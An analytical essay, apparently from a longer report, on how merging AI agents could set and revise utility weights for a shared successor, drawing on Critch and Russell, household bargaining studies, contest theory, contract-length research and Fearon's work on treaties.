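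### Weights that follow predictions

Critch's objection to fixed weights applies to agents with different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either cut the cake in half or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

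If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, although it amounts to a bet that will leave one of them with nothing.

A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. With equal weights it always cuts the cake, because 20 for each of them adds up to more than 30 for one. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, it always gives her everything. No fixed weight lets both of them expect 27, as Critch and Russell show.

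They also prove what a Pareto-optimal policy must do instead. It must use each agent's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that agent, which rules out Dai's suggestion of averaging the beliefs. It must also multiply each agent's starting weight by the probability that the agent gave to what the successor has observed since. After observations o, the weights stand in the ratio

w₁P₁(o) : w₂P₂(o)

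where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the two agents gave to those observations.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the successor observes an event to which A gave a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.4. Multiplying each agent's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for B. Dividing each product by their sum gives new weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If the event had not happened, the same calculation would have used probabilities of 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, and the new weights would have been 1/4 and 3/4.

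Both agents can welcome this rule beforehand. A thinks the event is 80% likely, so it expects an average weight of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 0.58. B thinks the event is 40% likely, so it expects 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 3/4, which is also about 0.58. The weights always add up to 1, so both expectations cannot be right, but each agent thinks the other is making a bad bet.

With the square-root utilities from the first worked example, the agents' shares of the resource are proportional to the squares of their weights. A would get 80% if the event happened and 10% if it did not. Fixed equal weights would give each agent a utility of about 0.71. Under the shifting weights, A expects a utility of about 0.78 and B expects about 0.75.

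After the event, B has 20% of the resource and a utility of about 0.45, and it would now prefer to have kept equal weights. But B may still think accepting the rule was sensible, given what it believed at the time.

### Why the successor would not resist the shift

A successor that maximizes a fixed weighted sum has a reason to stop anyone from changing the weights, because new weights would lead to outcomes that score lower by the current ones. Critch and Russell's rule avoids this problem. Their proof treats the weights as the odds of an imaginary coin toss that decides whether the world works as A believes and only A's goal counts, or the world works as B believes and only B's goal counts.

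The successor acts as if it did not know how the coin landed. When it observes something that A thought likely and B thought unlikely, heads becomes more probable, so the successor gives more priority to A's goal. It has learned something about the imaginary coin, but its overall goal has not changed. Critch describes the coin as a fiction that links facts about the world to the question of which goal is correct.

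If ten events of this kind happened in a row and B never revised its predictions, A's weight would rise above 99.9%. An agent that learns from its mistakes would lose less weight. For example, if B had started with a 10% credence that A's whole view of the world was right, it would have given any series of events at least a tenth of the probability that A gave it, so A's weight could never exceed 10/11, or about 91%.

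The theorem assumes that the agents know each other's beliefs when they build the successor and still disagree. Critch notes that this is unrealistic if one of them has evidence that the other lacks. If Bob has the evidence, Alice may prefer to learn from him rather than bet against him, and might give up some weight in return for it.

The agents may also misreport their beliefs. In the example with square-root utilities, A could claim to think the event only 70% likely. A's expected utility, calculated from its real beliefs, would then rise from 0.779 to 0.784, because it would keep more of the resource if the event did not happen. B's expected utility would fall.

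The rule also doesn't adjust the weights for changes in power that both agents foresaw with the same probabilities. Agents with identical beliefs keep their starting weights forever, even if one would have become far stronger by staying separate. Critch and Russell expect such contracts to help only if the parties still honor them after the bets are settled, and an agent that has just lost half its weight and can still leave may not honor them.

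### Weights that follow outside options

Economists have studied agreements that take this temptation into account. In *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to marriage, building on work by Thomas and Worrall (1988) on wage contracts and by Kocherlakota (1996) on risk sharing.

Under full commitment, a couple sets the weights at marriage and never changes them. With no commitment, the spouses bargain afresh in every period. Limited commitment lies between the two: the weights stay the same until one spouse would be better off leaving, and then move just far enough to make that spouse willing to stay. In each period,

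new weight = old weight + ν

where ν is zero for a spouse who already prefers to stay.

Such a rule preserves as much insurance as possible between people who are free to leave. Two spouses can protect each other against bad luck, such as a pay cut, by sharing their income. They would lose much of this protection if they bargained over the weights again after every pay cut, but if the weights never changed, a spouse with a much better option elsewhere might leave.

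In the example below, A and B start with equal weights. Each agent's utility is the logarithm of its share, so its share equals its weight. B could always get 30% by leaving, while the share A could get by leaving changes from year to year. For simplicity, each agent compares only the current year's shares.

| A's share | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A leaves | 30% | 45% | 60% | 30% |
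| Full commitment | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Limited commitment | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Nash bargaining every year | 50% | 58% | 65% | 50% |

In year 2, A's outside option improves, but A still does better by staying, so under limited commitment the weights don't change. In year 3, A would leave if it got less than 60%, so its share rises to 60%. In year 4, A's outside option returns to its original level, but A keeps the 60%. The weights therefore depend on past events as well as present ones, whereas agents who bargain every year ignore the past.

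Limited commitment still requires a good deal of commitment, as Theloudis and colleagues point out. In year 2, A could have demanded 58% but did not. In the models of Thomas and Worrall and of Kocherlakota, agents hold back because they fear later retaliation. This works only if their dealings have no known end, for the same reason that Salib and Goldstein's traders must not know which trade will be their last. Theloudis and colleagues model marriages that last a limited number of periods, so they have to assume the commitment.

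### Do couples keep the weights they married with?

Because researchers cannot observe the weights in a marriage, they study what spouses spend and how much they work. Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, used the US Consumer Expenditure Survey to study how households spread their spending over time. Full commitment predicts a special case of the pattern expected without it. Mazzocco tested whether the data fitted that special case and strongly rejected full commitment. Lise and Yamada (2019) also rejected it, using data on the spending and time use of individual spouses in Japan.

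These tests showed that the weights change but could not distinguish limited commitment from no commitment. Theloudis and colleagues separated the two by looking at past wages. If a wife's pay unexpectedly rises, her bargaining position improves, so she can work less while her husband works more. This effect should last under limited commitment, but with no commitment, last period's raise should not affect this period's bargain.

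They used data from 1999 to 2019 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey in which families were interviewed every two years during that period. The sample was married couples aged 21 to 65 in which both spouses worked, and the main test had 8,513 observations. They first removed the part of each wage change that was predictable from age, education and similar facts, and treated the rest as a surprise. They also controlled for income and wealth, since a richer couple may choose to work less.

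Their estimates imply that when a wife's wage unexpectedly rises by 10%, her husband works about four hours more per year in the next period. When his own wage rises by that much, he later works about 1.4 hours less. A wife works about 0.6 hours more after a rise in her husband's wage and 0.7 hours less after a rise in her own, though the first estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These changes are tiny compared with the average of 2,231 hours a year for men and 1,758 for women.

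The simplest version of the test rejected both full commitment and no commitment at the 0.1% level. A version with more economic structure still rejected no commitment, but less decisively. Under limited commitment, a weight should carry over completely until someone threatens to leave, but in one version of the model, raising a spouse's past weight by 10% increased the current weight by only about 0.15%. Many couples showed no shift, as if they were fully committed.

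Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, extended the test to 39,804 households in 15 European countries, using data from 2005 to 2019. Their version can also reject limited commitment, for example if a wife's past raise made her work more, which would mean that her weight had moved in the wrong direction.

The data rejected both full commitment and no commitment in 11 countries, though in a few of these only at the 10% significance level. A stricter test no longer rejected no commitment in Hungary or the Czech Republic. Limited commitment was not rejected in any country, though it came closest to rejection in Greece. In Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom, the data could not rule out any of the three.

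In most of the countries that fitted the theory, a 10% change in a spouse's past wage altered that spouse's current hours by up to 1% through the weights. Chiappori and colleagues note that this is smaller than the ordinary effect of higher pay on how much people want to work. In Italy and Luxembourg, the effect was as large as 3%.

Couples therefore seem to adjust the weights somewhat without starting over each time. But both studies include only couples who stayed together for at least three survey periods. A couple who tried to renegotiate and divorced soon afterward would not appear in the data, so the studies cannot show how often adjustment fails.

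Merged agents also differ from spouses, who can still earn if they leave. An agent that has given everything to a successor would have nothing if it left, so under the limited-commitment rule its weight would never rise. To make use of the rule, the agents would have to keep enough resources to leave, which would make their arrangement closer to Ngo's coalition than to a merger.

The studies also don't show that couples prefer adjustable weights. The law does not let people promise never to divorce, so couples may adjust because they have no way to commit. In theory, both spouses could expect to do better by committing fully at the start, since they could then insure each other completely. Defenders of permanent weights could argue that a merger offers agents the commitment that couples lack. But merged agents would also lose the freedom to leave, which, Theloudis and colleagues note, protects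 spouses from economic abuse and gives them a way out of a bad marriage.

### Review dates

Agents could agree to revisit the terms later instead of choosing a rule for every future change. Forethought considers this for a deal between the United States and China over future resources. The first agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and commit both sides to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. This would limit the damage if a country's values changed, or if its leaders relied on AI advice they did not fully understand.

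Forethought's precedent is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years. The signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and Forethought suggests that the review may have made the treaty possible. That is plausible, but a single treaty is not enough to tell how often such clauses help or cause trouble.

If one side is much stronger by the time of the review, the new terms will favor it, and the weaker side will lose the protection that a longer deal would have given it. Each side also has a reason to build up its strength before the review, and Forethought warns that this might cause the original deal to unravel.

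A simple model shows how wasteful such a race could be. Let V be the value of everything that the review could redistribute, and suppose each agent's share of it equals its share of the total spending on arms. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

V × a / (a + b) − a

and B's position is the same with the letters reversed. Each agent does best by spending V/4. They then split V equally, as they could have done without arming, but they have used up resources worth half of V.

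The race wastes less if the review can redistribute less. If the review could redistribute only a tenth of all resources, the race would waste 5% of the total. Forethought suggests a similar limit for individuals, who might be allowed to commit at most 10% of their claims on future resources in early deals. Merging agents could limit how far a review may move the weights, but that would make a large mistake harder to correct.

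Rules that automatically adjust the weights create different incentives. If the weights depend on how accurate each agent's predictions are, building weapons does not help, but an agent that keeps some influence of its own could try to make its predictions come true. If the weights depend on outside options, each agent has a reason to improve its own options. Theloudis and colleagues mention that couples may save too much for this reason.

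Limited commitment discourages agents from making small improvements to their outside options but can encourage large ones. In the table above, A gains nothing when its outside option rises from 30% to 45%, whereas yearly bargaining would give it another eight percentage points. But once A's outside option is worth more than its current share, A gains a full point for each further point the option rises, compared with about half a point under yearly bargaining.

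After a full merger, the original agents may no longer exist by the time of the review. The successor could keep a copy of each agent to represent that agent in the negotiation. The copies would have no resources to race with, but the settlement would have to specify what happens if they fail to agree.

If the old weights continued whenever the copies failed to agree, the copies would rarely change them. When both have the same beliefs, any new weights that helped one would hurt the other, so the other would refuse. The copies could still fix errors that harmed both, such as a gap in the combined utility function. If failure to agree meant dividing the resources again, the review could change much more, but the agents would be back to bargaining under the threat of a split.

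### Clauses that void the deal

Agents could also let a judge cancel the settlement if one of them had made a serious mistake. Courts already cancel some contracts that people signed under duress or because of certain mistakes, but not for poor judgment alone. Forethought considers broader grounds for canceling early deals over future resources. The parties could agree in advance on an AI model that would later decide whether the deal was badly conceived, given what they could have known when they made it.

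The judge would have to distinguish a mistake from bad luck. When the event that B thought only 40% likely happens, B regrets accepting the shifting weights. If regret were enough to void the deal, the loser of every bet would ask for its weight back, and neither agent could expect to gain from betting.

The case would be harder to decide if B argued that its prediction had been unreasonable from the start, because that would be a mistake and voiding the deal might seem fair. But the agents bet only because their predictions differ, and A may have accepted the rule because it thought B's prediction was poor. A judge who canceled every bet based on a poor prediction would remove many of the gains that Critch and Russell's rule offers. The agents could ask the judge to step in only when one of them had misunderstood the terms or made a reasoning error it would have recognized at the time.

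Canceling a merger also means giving the agents something back. A successor that has already turned an asteroid into paperclips cannot return the asteroid, though it could compensate B with resources it has not yet used. A voiding clause therefore protects B less as the successor uses up more resources.

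## Whether one negotiation costs less than many

Whether one negotiation uses fewer resources than many depends on how sharply agents increase their efforts to win as the stakes rise. Defenders of a one-shot settlement argue that merging agents bear the losses from conflict once instead of indefinitely. But agents will use more resources to win a negotiation over the whole future than one over the next year, because far more is at stake.

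### One contest or many

The arms race before a review date was a Tullock contest, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Effort means anything an agent spends on getting a larger share of the prize, such as weapons or delay. In *Informational Aspects of Conflict*, Wärneryd (2010) shows that if B spends y on a prize worth V to each side, A does best by spending √(yV) − y. When both sides respond this way, each spends V/4, as in the arms race, so together they spend half of what the prize is worth.

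Suppose the agents compete for a resource that yields 1 in every round, and their discount factor is 0.9. The whole future is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the agents spend 5 on a single contest for all of it. If they compete for each round separately, they spend 0.5 per round, which has a present value of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, the same amount they spend on the single contest.

The same result appears in research on rents, the profits that firms make from privileges such as a monopoly license. *Enduring Rents* (Aidt and Hillman, 2008) models a privilege that its holder keeps from one period to the next with probability p. When the holder loses it, the firms compete for it again. Firms spend more on each contest when the privilege is more secure, but the contests are rarer, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the winner of each contest in the example above has a 50% chance of keeping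 the resource for another round, winning is worth about 1.82, each contest costs about 0.91, and the expected cost of the whole series is still 5.

In the main case, the firms together spend as much as the prize is worth, but the result holds whenever spending is proportional to the prize. The result also means that a settlement that might break down has the same total conflict cost as one that is sure to last.

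The timing does differ, because the single contest uses up all 5 units at the start, while agents who compete every round can stop if they find a way to live together. If they stopped after five rounds, they would have spent only about 2 units in today's terms. Aidt and Hillman make a similar point about abolishing privileges. With a discount factor of 0.9 and privileges that last two years on average, permanently abolishing a privilege when its holder loses it avoids about 81% of the cost of competing for it. If the first winner keeps the privilege forever, abolishing it avoids none of the cost because the firms have already spent everything.

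### What would make one contest cheaper or dearer

Small changes to the example can make either one negotiation or many cost less. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates, and give the total cost to both agents in today's terms.

| Assumption | One contest | A contest every round |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contest | 5 | 5 |
| Each contest also has a fixed cost of 0.1 | 5.1 | 6 |
| Separate agents pay 0.2 per round for guards | 5 | 7 |
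| Neither agent can spend more than 1 per round | 2 | 5 |
| Effort beyond 2 units has no effect | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Each agent has 0.25 units of effort for free | 4.5 | 0 |

The simplest reason to negotiate only once is that each negotiation may take a fixed amount of work. Whatever the stakes, the agents may have to exchange information and check each other's claims before they can agree.

Standing armaments also favor a single settlement, but only if the agents need them regardless of how much is at stake, for example to guard against a surprise attack. If each agent can choose how many weapons to maintain, it maintains fewer when upkeep is high, and in a Tullock contest total spending stays at half the prize.

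A limit on spending helps because the agents would otherwise spend more on the single contest than they can raise. In the example, each would like to spend 2.5 at once on a resource that yields only 1 per round. If neither can raise more than 1, they have to settle all future rounds by spending 2 between them.

The last two rows adapt examples from Gürtler's *Short-term or long-term contracts?*, which examines how long a government contract should last if firms waste money competing for it. Gürtler finds that firms waste less under long contracts if their spending grows more slowly than the contract's value. This happens when extra effort soon stops being useful, so a firm has little reason to spend more competing for a very large contract than for a moderately large one. If spending grows faster than the contract's value, firms waste less under short contracts.

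Free effort can have this second effect. Suppose each agent already has some strength that takes no extra effort to acquire, such as weapons it built for another purpose. A single round is then too small a prize to justify spending anything more, so the agents split the rounds evenly and spend nothing. The whole future is worth ten times as much as one round, and each agent would spend 2.25 to try to win it. This is a serious problem for defenders of merging, because two AIs capable of fighting a war would probably have some such strength when they met.

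When agents differ in patience, a single contest can reduce spending but make the outcome much less equal. Wärneryd shows that rivals with unequal stakes spend less in total than rivals with equal stakes of the same average. Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.95 and B has one of 0.8, so that the future is worth 20 to A and 5 to B. In a single contest, A spends 3.2 and B spends 0.8. If they competed every round, their discounted spending would total 5 for A and 1.25 for B. But the single contest cuts B's chance of winning from one half to one fifth, and B's expected gain after spending from 1.25 to 0.2. B would be right to refuse the single contest, even though the total saving is large.

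Agents who compete repeatedly may also be able to avoid spending anything. In Gürtler's model, the firms can agree not to compete for contracts, and to go back to competing forever if anyone breaks the agreement. Shorter contracts make the agreement easier to sustain, because a cheater gains less and the punishment comes sooner.

In the standard contest with a discount factor of 0.9, agents whose deals each cover one, two or three rounds can keep such a promise. If each deal covers four or more rounds, a cheater gains more than it later loses. For a three-round deal, a cheater who wins the whole prize with a tiny effort gains about 1.36 and later loses about 1.82. For a four-round deal, the gain is about 1.72 and the loss about 1.64. A permanent settlement has no later rounds in which to punish a cheater, so this method cannot restrain spending on it. The promise also requires each agent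 to see whether the other is spending anything, which may be difficult when the spending is on secret research.

### How often to renegotiate

The choice is not only between one negotiation and a negotiation every round. Agents could also settle their terms for a number of years and then negotiate again. Let C be the cost of each negotiation and T the number of years between negotiations. Just after a negotiation, the terms suit the circumstances, but each year the agents lose k more than the year before because the terms have become outdated. Over T years, these losses add up to kT²/2. The average cost per year is therefore

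C / T + kT / 2

The first part falls as negotiations become rarer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2C / k)

With C = 8 and k = 1, the agents should renegotiate every four years. Negotiating then costs them an average of 2 a year, and outdated terms cost them another 2. Renegotiating either every year or every 16 years would cost them a total of 8.5 a year.

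This answer depends on losses growing without limit. Suppose instead that they grow at the same rate but never exceed 3 a year. If the agents negotiate only once, their average yearly cost approaches 3, which is less than the average of 4 from renegotiating every four years. In this example, a single negotiation is best whenever the limit is below 4. At exactly 4, it does as well as renegotiating every four years.

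The answer also assumes that a negotiation costs the same however long the agreement lasts. In the contest model, agents spend more when more is at stake. If C is proportional to T, so that C = cT, the average cost becomes c + kT/2, and the agents should renegotiate as often as they can. If C also includes a fixed amount F, the best interval is √(2F / k). The proportional part doesn't affect this interval because it adds c to the average cost whatever T is. So even if agents spend most of the cost of negotiating on fighting over shares, only the fixed part gives them a reason to negotiate rarely.

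AI that made negotiating cheaper would shorten the best interval between negotiations. If C fell from 8 to 0.8, the agents should renegotiate about every 15 months instead of every four years. Each negotiation would cost a tenth as much, but their average yearly cost would fall by only about two-thirds, from 4 to about 1.3, because they would negotiate more often.

For a merger, k may be very small. When circumstances change, the successor finds new ways to maximize the same combined function. Unless the agents' beliefs differ or the function has gaps, changing the weights would help one agent only at the other's expense, so keeping the old weights causes no joint loss.

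A treaty that assigns particular asteroids to each agent becomes outdated faster, because one agent may later discover a better use for an asteroid that belongs to the other. With C = 8 and k = 0.01, the best interval would be 40 years. The interval calculation therefore supports permanent terms more strongly for a merger than for a treaty.

### Evidence from labor contracts

Unions and employers face a similar choice when they decide how long a wage contract should last. Gray (1978), in *On Indexation and Contract Length*, gave the standard model. Knowles (2010), in *Discussion*, explains that in this model each new contract has a fixed cost, and economic shocks gradually make the agreed wage less suitable. The shocks accumulate at random, so the expected loss grows steadily with time, as in the interval calculation. Larger shocks correspond to a larger k and favor shorter contracts. Doubling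 k in the interval formula shortens the best interval by about 29%.

Gray's contracts can also include indexation, which automatically adjusts wages when prices change. The best contract is longest when the degree of indexation is right, and it gets shorter as indexation moves away from that level. By the same reasoning, merging agents could go longer without renegotiating if they had a good rule for adjusting their terms. Dye (1985), in *Optimal Length of Labor Contracts*, examined Gray's theory and also analyzed contracts of random rather than fixed length.

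The main prediction has some support. Rich and Tracy (2004), in *Uncertainty and Labor Contract Durations*, studied American labor contracts from 1970 to 1995 and found that the parties wanted shorter contracts when they faced more uncertainty, whether nominal (about money and prices) or real (about things like productivity). Their results also suggest that sharing risk was not the main concern. In Canada, Fay and Lavoie (2010) found that contracts tended to be shorter when inflation was more uncertain, but real uncertainty seemed to make no difference.

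Knowles questions the Canadian results. Fay and Lavoie measured uncertainty by past variability, which may differ from how uncertain the negotiators felt. Canadian contracts were also moving toward no indexation at all, which Gray's model cannot explain as long as real shocks are possible. And contracts may be less rigid than the model assumes, since overtime pay lets a firm respond to a busy period without reopening the agreement.

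On balance, the studies suggest that negotiators weigh the burden of bargaining against the risk of outdated terms. This evidence helps show how often separate agents should renegotiate, but it is little help in judging whether they would do better to merge, because a union and an employer remain separate whatever they sign. In Gray's model, a single planner chooses the contract to minimize the total loss, so the model also leaves out the struggle over shares.

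### Linking many decisions

Agents can lose from a negotiation even if they spend nothing on it, because each may hide how much it values something. One large negotiation may have an advantage here because the agents can consider many issues together.

Suppose agents A and B both want the same two asteroids. The first is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, and the second is worth 1 to A and 2 to B. If they decide about each asteroid separately, each agent can say that it badly needs the one under discussion. The claims cancel out, so they toss a coin for each asteroid, and each agent gets an average of 1.5 in total. If they decide about both together and each may call only one asteroid important, each has a reason to name the one it values more, and each then gets 2.

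*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) extends this idea to any number of similar decisions. In one of its examples, a seller values an item at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer values it at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. All the values are equally likely, and each side knows only its own. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, at a price halfway between the two values.

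With a single item, the buyer has a reason to lie. If the seller is honest, a buyer with a value of 1 expects to gain 0.25 by telling the truth but 0.33 by claiming a value of 0.6. The lying buyer misses some trades but pays less for the others. A 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite implies that no other rule can solve the problem for a single item if both sides can refuse to trade and nobody subsidizes them.

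If the two sides trade many items, each side can be required to report each of the five possible values for exactly a fifth of them. A buyer who understates the value of one item must then overstate the value of another. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, under this rule, there is an equilibrium in which the agents are as truthful as the quotas allow. As the number of items grows, the loss per item from private information approaches zero in every equilibrium. The method does not require comparing the agents' utilities, so it does not matter that utility has no natural unit.

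A quota sometimes forces even an honest agent to lie, because its true values rarely fall into exactly equal fifths. With K items, the share of forced lies is on the order of 1/√K, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many items. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined mechanism for two traders, under which the loss shrinks exponentially. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the original definition of truthfulness but confirmed the main theorem.

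Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the quotas also work when decisions come one after another, provided the agents are patient enough, so this result favors a settlement that covers everything less than it first seems to. Two separate AIs could agree on quotas for the next thousand asteroids and still keep their own goals and resources. But they would have to commit to the whole series. If an agent could withdraw from single trades, it could decline any trade in which the quota had forced it to report a false value, and the theorem would no longer hold in general.

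The method also needs many independent decisions and a known distribution of values, but a merger has only one ratio of weights to settle. If A exaggerates its military strength to get a larger weight, it will not have to understate that strength when settling another. Linking can help agents reveal which resources they value most, but it does not stop them from bluffing about the weights.

### Trading repeatedly with hidden values

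Separate agents can also reduce these losses without quotas. Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, study a buyer and a seller who meet every period. Each time, the seller has a new perishable item, and both sides draw new values for it, independent of earlier ones.

One way to get a buyer and a seller to report their values truthfully is to have the buyer pay the seller's reported value and the seller receive the buyer's. Each agent's report then affects only whether they trade, not the price it pays or receives. But if the buyer values the item at 0.8 and the seller at 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8, so an outsider has to supply the missing 0.5.

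The traders can pay for this with a regular fee. If their values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 1/6 per period, and a fee of 1/12 from each trader covers it. Each gains 1/6 from trade on average and keeps 1/12 after the fee. The temptation to leave is greatest in a period without trade, when a trader owes the fee and gets nothing in return. It stays if the future is worth at least as much as the fee:

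δ / (1 − δ) × 1/12 ≥ 1/12

This holds for any discount factor of at least 0.5, the threshold that Athey and Miller prove more generally. Traders can meet it without being very patient, but they need an insurer with unlimited funds because shortfalls and surpluses accumulate at random and will eventually exceed any limit.

Without outside money, the traders do much worse. In many cases they can do no better than fix a price and let each side accept or refuse it. With a price of 0.5 in the same example, they trade a quarter of the time and gain 0.5 on average when they do. Their average gain is therefore 1/8 per period, or 75% of the 1/6 available, and it doesn't increase if they are more patient.

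A limited line of credit recovers most of the rest. In Athey and Miller's mechanism, the traders normally trade efficiently but change how they trade when the account nears its upper or lower limit. They capture 90.1% of the possible gains with a discount factor of 0.67 and 98.9% with a discount factor of 0.95. A different mechanism captures all the gains if the discount factor is at least 0.93. The account could be a bank loan or the traders' own savings, but someone has to stop the traders from withdrawing more than the rules allow.

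These results use a strict standard of honesty: telling the truth must be a trader's best choice even if it has learned the other's value. That seems appropriate for AIs that might spy on each other. If each trader knows only its own value until the deal closes, sufficiently patient traders can trade efficiently without outside money.

Private information is therefore a weaker argument for merging than Dai's comparison with companies suggests. Patient agents with adequate reserves might lose only about 1% of their gains from trade because of it, so private information alone would justify a merger only if merging lost them less than that.

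This assumes that an agent's value for one item reveals nothing about its value for the next. The paperclip AI's need for metal may last for centuries, so it has a reason to hide that need in every trade. Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, find that efficient voluntary trade without subsidies is possible only if values are not too persistent and traders do not have too much private information about how those values will change. They also find that trading more often does not necessarily help, even where greater patience would. Very fast AIs therefore cannot count on solving the problem by making more deals per second.

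Merging would also leave the problem of persistent values in place. An agent that can profit from misstating its needs in a trade can also misstate its utility function when the agents design their successor. If the agents keep trading, the other side may notice the misstatements and change its terms, but a successor would go on maximizing the false function.

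## What changes when everything depends on one negotiation

An agent that bargains over its permanent merger weight has more reason to hold out than one that bargains over a year's trade, because it keeps whatever it wins. Treaties have a similar problem. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) divides cooperation between states into two stages. The states first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, and then each has to keep to the agreement even though it could gain for a while by cheating.

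A longer future makes the second stage easier. Suppose a state gets z per period by cooperating and a by cheating, until the other side notices after a time Δ. From then on neither cooperates, and the cheater loses k per period. If r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, it keeps the agreement as long as

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + k) / (a − z)]

With a = 1.5, z = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.69. At a discount rate of 0.1 (a discount factor of about 0.9), the agreement holds if the other side notices cheating within 6.9 periods. At a rate of 0.05, the limit rises to 13.9 periods. Unequal terms are harder to enforce because the side that gets less is more tempted to cheat. If z were 0.2, for example, the limit at a rate of 0.1 would fall to 4.3 periods.

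But a longer future also makes the first stage harder. States that expect an agreement to last will fight harder over its terms than states that expect it to collapse. Fearon suggests that states may find it harder to agree on the rules of an international regime the stronger they expect it to be. A merger that nobody could undo would be an extreme case of this problem.

### How long each side holds out

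Fearon treats the bargaining stage as a war of attrition. Only two deals are possible, each side prefers a different one, and both lose by waiting until one of them gives in.

Let the better deal be worth D more per period than the worse one, and let each period of delay cost each side c compared with accepting the worse deal. Winning is then worth D/r. If the other side gives in at a rate of λ per period, an agent that waits gains λD/r per period on average and loses c. In equilibrium these must be equal, since otherwise the agent would either give in immediately or never. Each side therefore gives in at the rate

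λ = rc / D

and because either of them may do so, the expected delay is

1 / (2λ) = D / (2rc)

With D = 0.2, c = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the dispute lasts 10 periods on average. If r falls to 0.05, it lasts 20.

Fearon's formula gives the same result once c includes the direct losses from not cooperating and the forgone benefits of the worse deal. In one of Fearon's examples, D is a fifth of c and the states discount the future by 10% a year. With these values, the formula above gives an average delay of one year, which matches Fearon's figure of a 63% chance of agreement within the first year.

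On average, the delay uses up the whole prize, twice the share that rivals waste in a Tullock contest. Together, the two sides lose D/r, or 2 units in today's terms when r is 0.1, and neither expects to do better than if it had accepted the worse deal at the start. Other equilibria have less delay, and in those one side may give in right away.

Shorter deals do not reduce the total loss. If each deal lasted five periods, winning would be worth less and each dispute would take about 3.9 periods instead of 10. But the agents would have another dispute whenever a deal ran out, and each would still expect to get no more than it would from accepting the worse deal forever.

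A risk that the talks collapse shortens the delay. Suppose that r is 0.05 and that each period also carries a 5% risk of permanent collapse, after which both sides go on losing c forever. Each side then gives in twice as fast as before, and the average dispute lasts 6.7 periods instead of 20, but a third of these disputes end in collapse.

### Bargaining over a continuous weight

Merging agents can choose any weight between 0 and 1, so they can compromise in ways that Fearon's two states cannot. Fearon accepts that this difference matters. In standard models where the parties know everything about each other and can make any offer, they agree immediately, however patient they are.

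Private information can bring the delay back. In a second model, Fearon lets each state's cost of delay lie anywhere between 1 and 2, and each state knows only its own. At a discount rate of 0.1, a state with a cost of 1.1 will hold out for 17 periods, and one with a cost of 1.9 for only half a period. The average dispute lasts about 10.8 periods, and halving the discount rate doubles this. A state with a low cost of delay waits to prove that its cost is low, and when the discount rate falls, each period of waiting hurts less, so it has to wait longer to prove the same thing.

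This model still allows only two deals. When the parties can make any offer and have private information, some equilibria involve long delays and others almost none, so the theory does not determine how two AIs would behave. An AI with a discount rate close to zero, which values a paperclip in a billion years as much as one today, would be at particular risk of a long standoff.

Having other potential partners may discourage holding out. In negotiations among several states, the others may make a deal without a state that holds out, and Fearon notes that this risk works much like a higher discount rate. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled, France and Germany raised the prospect of going ahead on their own. An AI that demanded too much weight could likewise be left out of a merger among its rivals, but the last two AIs would have no other partners.

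### Trade rounds and arms talks

Fearon's evidence comes mainly from trade and arms control. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, which ended in 1967, negotiators made the key concessions only when the American delegation's negotiating authority from Congress was about to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to bind them.

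The World Trade Organization's members raised the stakes further in the next round, the Doha Round, which began in 2001. They agreed to treat nearly all the issues as a single undertaking, so in principle no part was final until they had agreed on everything. Such a rule lets a country accept a loss on one issue in return for a gain on another, but it also lets one dispute hold up the rest. The talks broke down in 2008 over farm trade, and members later concluded a separate agreement on customs procedures. Two merging AIs would probably have less difficulty, because they would need only each other's consent and would have one ratio of weights to settle. But they would have no smaller agreement to fall back on unless they had prepared one.

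The early Cold War fits the war of attrition more closely. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Both sides were paying for an arms race they could have ended, but Dulles wanted to wait for better terms. The two sides bargained seriously once satellites could check compliance. The main obstacles to the first agreement on strategic arms were then the number and placement of missile defenses and which missiles to count.

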